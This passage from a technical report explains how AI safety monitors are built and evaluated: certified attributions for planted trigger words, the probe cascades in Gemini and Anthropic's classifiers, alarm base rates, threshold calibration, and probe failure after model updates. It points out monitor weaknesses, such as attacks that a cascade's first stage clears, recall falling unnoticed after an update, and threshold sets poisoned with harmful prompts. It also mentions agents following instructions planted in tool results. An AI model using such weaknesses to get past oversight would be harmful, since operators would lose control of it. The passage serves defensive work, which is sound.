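A flip rate is the average effect of ordinary variation. A worst-case guarantee needs a precise set of changes that an attacker may make, and a proof that none of them alters the verdict. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance and the attacker can move the input by at most d, the verdict is safe when

|s − t| > L · d

With L = 2 and d = 0.1, the system could act on scores more than 0.2 from the threshold and send the rest to a person. For most explanation methods nobody knows L, but a designer could instead apply the noise procedure to the complete rule and use the majority verdict. With σ = 0.15 and a majority of at least 99%, the radius would be about 0.35. Establishing that majority with 99.9% confidence would take 688 runs of the rule, even if all of them agreed.

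The guarantee must cover the output as well as the stability of the verdict. It must show that either no permitted change can make the output wrong or the explanation will reveal any change that does. Otherwise, if a small change makes the output wrong and the score provably cannot cross the threshold, the filter will release the wrong output.

Wang and Jia prove a result of the second kind for classifiers that vote. The classifier hides most of the words in a text, predicts a label from the k words that remain, and repeats this for many random groups of words. The label with the most votes wins, and the attribution of word i is

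αᵢ = (1/k) · (share of groups that contain word i and vote for the winning label)

Ten words form 45 groups of two, and each word belongs to nine of them, so an attacker who changes one word can affect only nine votes. Reversing a vote of 26 to 19 requires at least four of those nine to switch. Every switched vote comes from a group that contains the changed word, which raises that word's attribution for the new label. Wang and Jia use the margin of the vote and the number of words an attacker may change to calculate how many of the changed words must appear among the highest-ranked ones.

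In film reviews with planted trigger words, the five highest-ranked words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The attribution takes about 0.03 seconds because the votes already exist. But a system that doesn't already vote would need about 1,000 model runs per text, and the researchers used 10,000 for the certificates. The guarantee covers fewer of the changed words as the attacker changes more of them. It also applies only to the list of words. An honest text has highest-ranked words too, so the system still needs a way to tell which words on the list someone planted.

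## How are internal signals used and maintained in deployed monitors?

Certifying one verdict can take hundreds of runs of a rule, which is impractical for every message to a popular chatbot. Google and Anthropic instead check their traffic with activation probes, which lack such guarantees but need almost no extra computation. Both companies published details in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, covers requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting conversations that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both systems use a cascade, in which a probe checks every exchange and a language model that needs much more computation checks only a small share.

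### One score for a very long prompt

The Gemini probe reads one layer in the middle of the model and combines the activations at every token into a single score. Prompts can exceed 900,000 tokens, and only a few may be harmful. Suppose a prompt has 10 harmful tokens that score +5 each and 9,990 other tokens that score −1 each. The average is −0.994, compared with −1 for a prompt without the harmful tokens, so a probe that averages would miss the attack.

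Taking the highest token score would catch it, but a long prompt gives harmless tokens many chances to score high by accident. One probe based on maximum scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that the researchers selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of [ Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ], where j covers the ten tokens ending at t

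Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a weight that the probe learns to compute. In the example, the score is 5 with the attack and −1 without it. The table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
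|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well although its training data contained none. Training a probe on long prompts directly gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did worse on conversations in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns, missing about twice as many as Flash did. More training data might help, since the training set had only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones.

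These results are from test sets. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, but the paper does not report how often those probes flag live traffic.

### The cascade step by step

In the Gemini cascade, the system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above a higher one. Flash decides the cases in between. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Error was lowest when Flash received 8% of cases according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix.

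Anthropic's system works as follows:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer, a linear probe reads the activations from all layers at each token. A running average smooths the scores, so one stray token with a high score is less likely to cause an alarm.
2. If the smoothed score stays below a threshold, the answer continues as normal.
3. Otherwise, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task reads both the request and the answer.
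4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result exceeds a second threshold:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, z is −0.7. With a threshold of 0, the answer would go ahead even though the probe flagged it. The probe cannot cause a refusal without the second stage. This is useful because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

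In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the average cost of a cascade as

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second. Anthropic's previous cascade used a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the cost of the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its cost was therefore about 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. With a probe, c₁ is close to zero and the cost is about 0.055c₂, or one-eighth as much, which matches the saving that the January paper reports. The extra delay also affects only the exchanges that the probe escalates.

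The next table compares four generations of the system. The last column counts attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
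| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining computing overhead at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first published version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate published for the first version. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests.

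It is less certain that the newest system is also the most secure. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of all three older systems.

There is better evidence that the probe and the separate classifier work well together. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the defences, a weighted average of their scores let fewer harmful answers through than either alone or a combination of two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. If two scores have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.87 when ρ is 0.5. The researchers chose the weights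 on the test data, which slightly favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well. The baseline was also strong, since it was a language model that read the whole conversation.

However, the second stage can't catch anything that the first stage clears. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. The first threshold therefore has to be low, which produces many false alarms.

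### When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful

Most alarms are false when harmful exchanges are rare, even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million exchanges, there are

- 100 harmful exchanges, of which the monitor flags 90
- 999,900 harmless exchanges, of which it flags about 1,000.

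Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms, about 8%, are right. Perfect recall would raise this to 9%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be right.

If every alarm led to a refusal, the system would turn away about 11 harmless users for each harmful exchange it stopped. That may be acceptable for preventing biological weapons, but not for preventing rude messages. If an alarm instead leads to a second check, harmless users experience at most a short delay, so the first stage can be more sensitive. Anthropic's probe would escalate 55,000 of the million exchanges, of which at most 100 could be harmful. Refusing all 55,000 would make the product unusable, while checking them adds about 1% to the computation.

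Even with the second stage, the full system would refuse 0.05% of the million exchanges, or 500, and at this assumed rate of harm at least 400 of those refusals would be wrong. Anthropic does not give the real rate of harm in these sources.

The same arithmetic applies when choosing a threshold. The Gemini researchers minimized a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. Because these weights apply to rates, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms if there are 9,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the classifiers had missed too many. For the selected type of probe, the change lowered the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the share of ordinary prompts flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

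Many probes in research have false positive rates far above 0.1%. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect faulty tool calls. At 90% recall, they flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. If one call in ten were faulty, 23% of the larger models' alarms would be correct. That could be good enough to trigger an automatic check that takes little compute, but not to stop the agent at every alarm, because it would get little done.

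### Measuring at the intended threshold

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) combined activations with text features to detect high-stakes requests. The monitor's AUROC was 0.957, but at a threshold designed to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, it caught only 64% of the high-stakes ones.

Another of Gao's monitors predicted whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool result. It had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. In the same test, two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%. Only 75 test cases could produce false alarms, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if those cases resembled the ones used to set the threshold.

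Gao counted false alarms per task because they accumulate over repeated checks. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as one case before they choose a threshold.

They also need enough harmless cases, calculated the same way as for the stability certificate. If they set the threshold at the highest score among 59 independent harmless cases, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of new ones will exceed it. To lower that limit to 0.05%, they need about 6,000 cases. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 usable cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

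The cases used to set a monitor's threshold must resemble the traffic it will receive. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of harmless chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. The rate can also be lower than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the two oldest systems in their comparison to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and the systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

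Some methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) can limit either false alarms or missed detections, but a strict limit on missed detections leads to many false alarms, and reducing both requires a better score.

### What a model update does to a probe

Companies regularly change the models they serve, while a probe keeps the weights it learned from the old model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small language models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The June study covered 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and probe training run. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

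| Update | Cells | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same add-on merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization is meant to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The cells are not all independent evidence, because the second and third rows are nearly the same experiment and many cells differ only in layer or training run. Still, the difference between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models.

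The frequency of large drops also varied with the monitored property. They affected 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled personal information, which may partly explain the high rate for that property. But the refusal probe stayed comparatively stable after safety fine-tuning, so a probe doesn't necessarily fail when an update targets the behaviour it monitors.

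New probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived the update but moved to a different direction in the activations. In a simplified example, a probe reads the first of two numbers, and fine-tuning swaps them. The probe then reads the wrong number until they are swapped back. Realignment estimates such a correction by running the same prompts through the old and new models and finding a map A such that, for each new activation h, Ah approximates the old activation. The system then applies the old probe to Ah instead of h. The prompts don't need labels because the method only compares activations.

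Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion for repair was lenient, requiring recovery of only half of the lost AUROC, but realignment often recovered much more. For personal information, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

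AUROC does not measure whether the old threshold still works after an update. An update can shift nearly all scores in the same direction, unlike numerical noise in serving. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount.

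Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost this result in public language models. With probes and thresholds frozen, they compared 18 cases before and after an update. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18. Under Duan's criteria, none of these probes would have counted as stale.

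The false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases in the first group, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the second group, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in 2 of 9 cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. The fall came after an update from one version of Mistral 7B to the next, when the monitor's recall also dropped from 0.738 to 0.365. This was arguably the most dangerous result, because an operator who watched only the number of complaints might have taken it for an improvement.

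Realignment often left the threshold wrong. The false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it was simpler and worked better. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

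Resetting the threshold restores the target false positive rate but does not guarantee good recall, so operators also need labelled harmful prompts to measure recall after each update. They must protect the stored harmless prompts used to set the threshold from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into the set, the threshold rose so much that the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

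### Moving a probe to another model

Realignment needs an old and a new version of the same model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, propose a way to use one probe on unrelated models, whose activations may not even have the same number of values. They run a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, through each model. The probe then reads only the angles between the activations for a new input and those for each anchor:

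angle(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

If fine-tuning swaps two numbers in every activation, all these angles stay the same. Different models do not match this neatly, but their angles should be similar if they organize texts in similar ways. The October study combined the activations from all layers, so it did not need to determine which layers correspond between two models.

A probe moved to a new model, without any labels from that model, kept 85% to 99% of its AUROC above chance when averaged over each type of task. For unsafe answers in one dataset, a probe trained on the same model had an AUROC of 0.949, and a transferred one had 0.864. The transferable probes also degraded less than ordinary ones when the researchers fine-tuned or quantized the models.

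Some transfers failed completely. Probes from other models predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem with an AUROC of only 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The model contained the information, but in a form the transferred probes could not use. Losses from transfer were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured recall at a 10% false positive rate, still far above the rate Anthropic's system allows. A transferred probe can serve as a first monitor for a new model, but its operator still needs labelled cases from that model to test whether it works.

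### Running an attribution rule under the same limits

An attribution rule has to meet the same compute limits, and most attribution methods need far more computation than a probe. Suppose a rule uses 32 ablation runs, as in the ContextCite example, and each run takes as much compute as the original exchange. Running the rule on every exchange would multiply total compute by 33. Running it on the 5.5% of exchanges that Anthropic's probe escalates would add 176%, and running it only on the 0.05% that the full system would refuse would add 1.6%. A method that takes 20 seconds, as TPA does, would delay one exchange in 18 if it ran on all escalated exchanges, and one in 2,000 if it ran only on those the system would refuse.

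Attributions are therefore most practical as a late check on a few cases. Designers would have to measure how much attributions add on those cases, because earlier stages have already handled the easy ones. An attribution score that improves error detection across all traffic may add nothing on the remaining cases, or may help only on them.

The threshold needs the same care as a probe's. A designer who wants the museum rule to withhold no more than 1% of correct answers has to set the threshold using correct answers to the kinds of questions the system receives, rather than copy a factor of 2 from another paper. Updating the model can also make the threshold obsolete, as a new hospital did for the radiograph classifier. If fine-tuning made the model rely less on its context and halved every drop in log-probability, the answers would keep the same ranking, but one whose largest drop fell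 from 1.0 to 0.5 would no longer pass the threshold of 0.69.

Ablation has an advantage over a probe after a model update because it stores no weights and measures the new model directly. Systems such as TPA and CRV lose part of this advantage because they train a second model on the attributions, and that second model can become outdated.

Rechecking the threshold may take more work for the museum rule than for a probe that reads requests. A harmless request is still harmless after a model update, so the probe's operators can reuse their stored prompts. The museum rule judges answers, and the new model may answer the same questions differently, so someone has to check which new answers are correct before using them to set the threshold.
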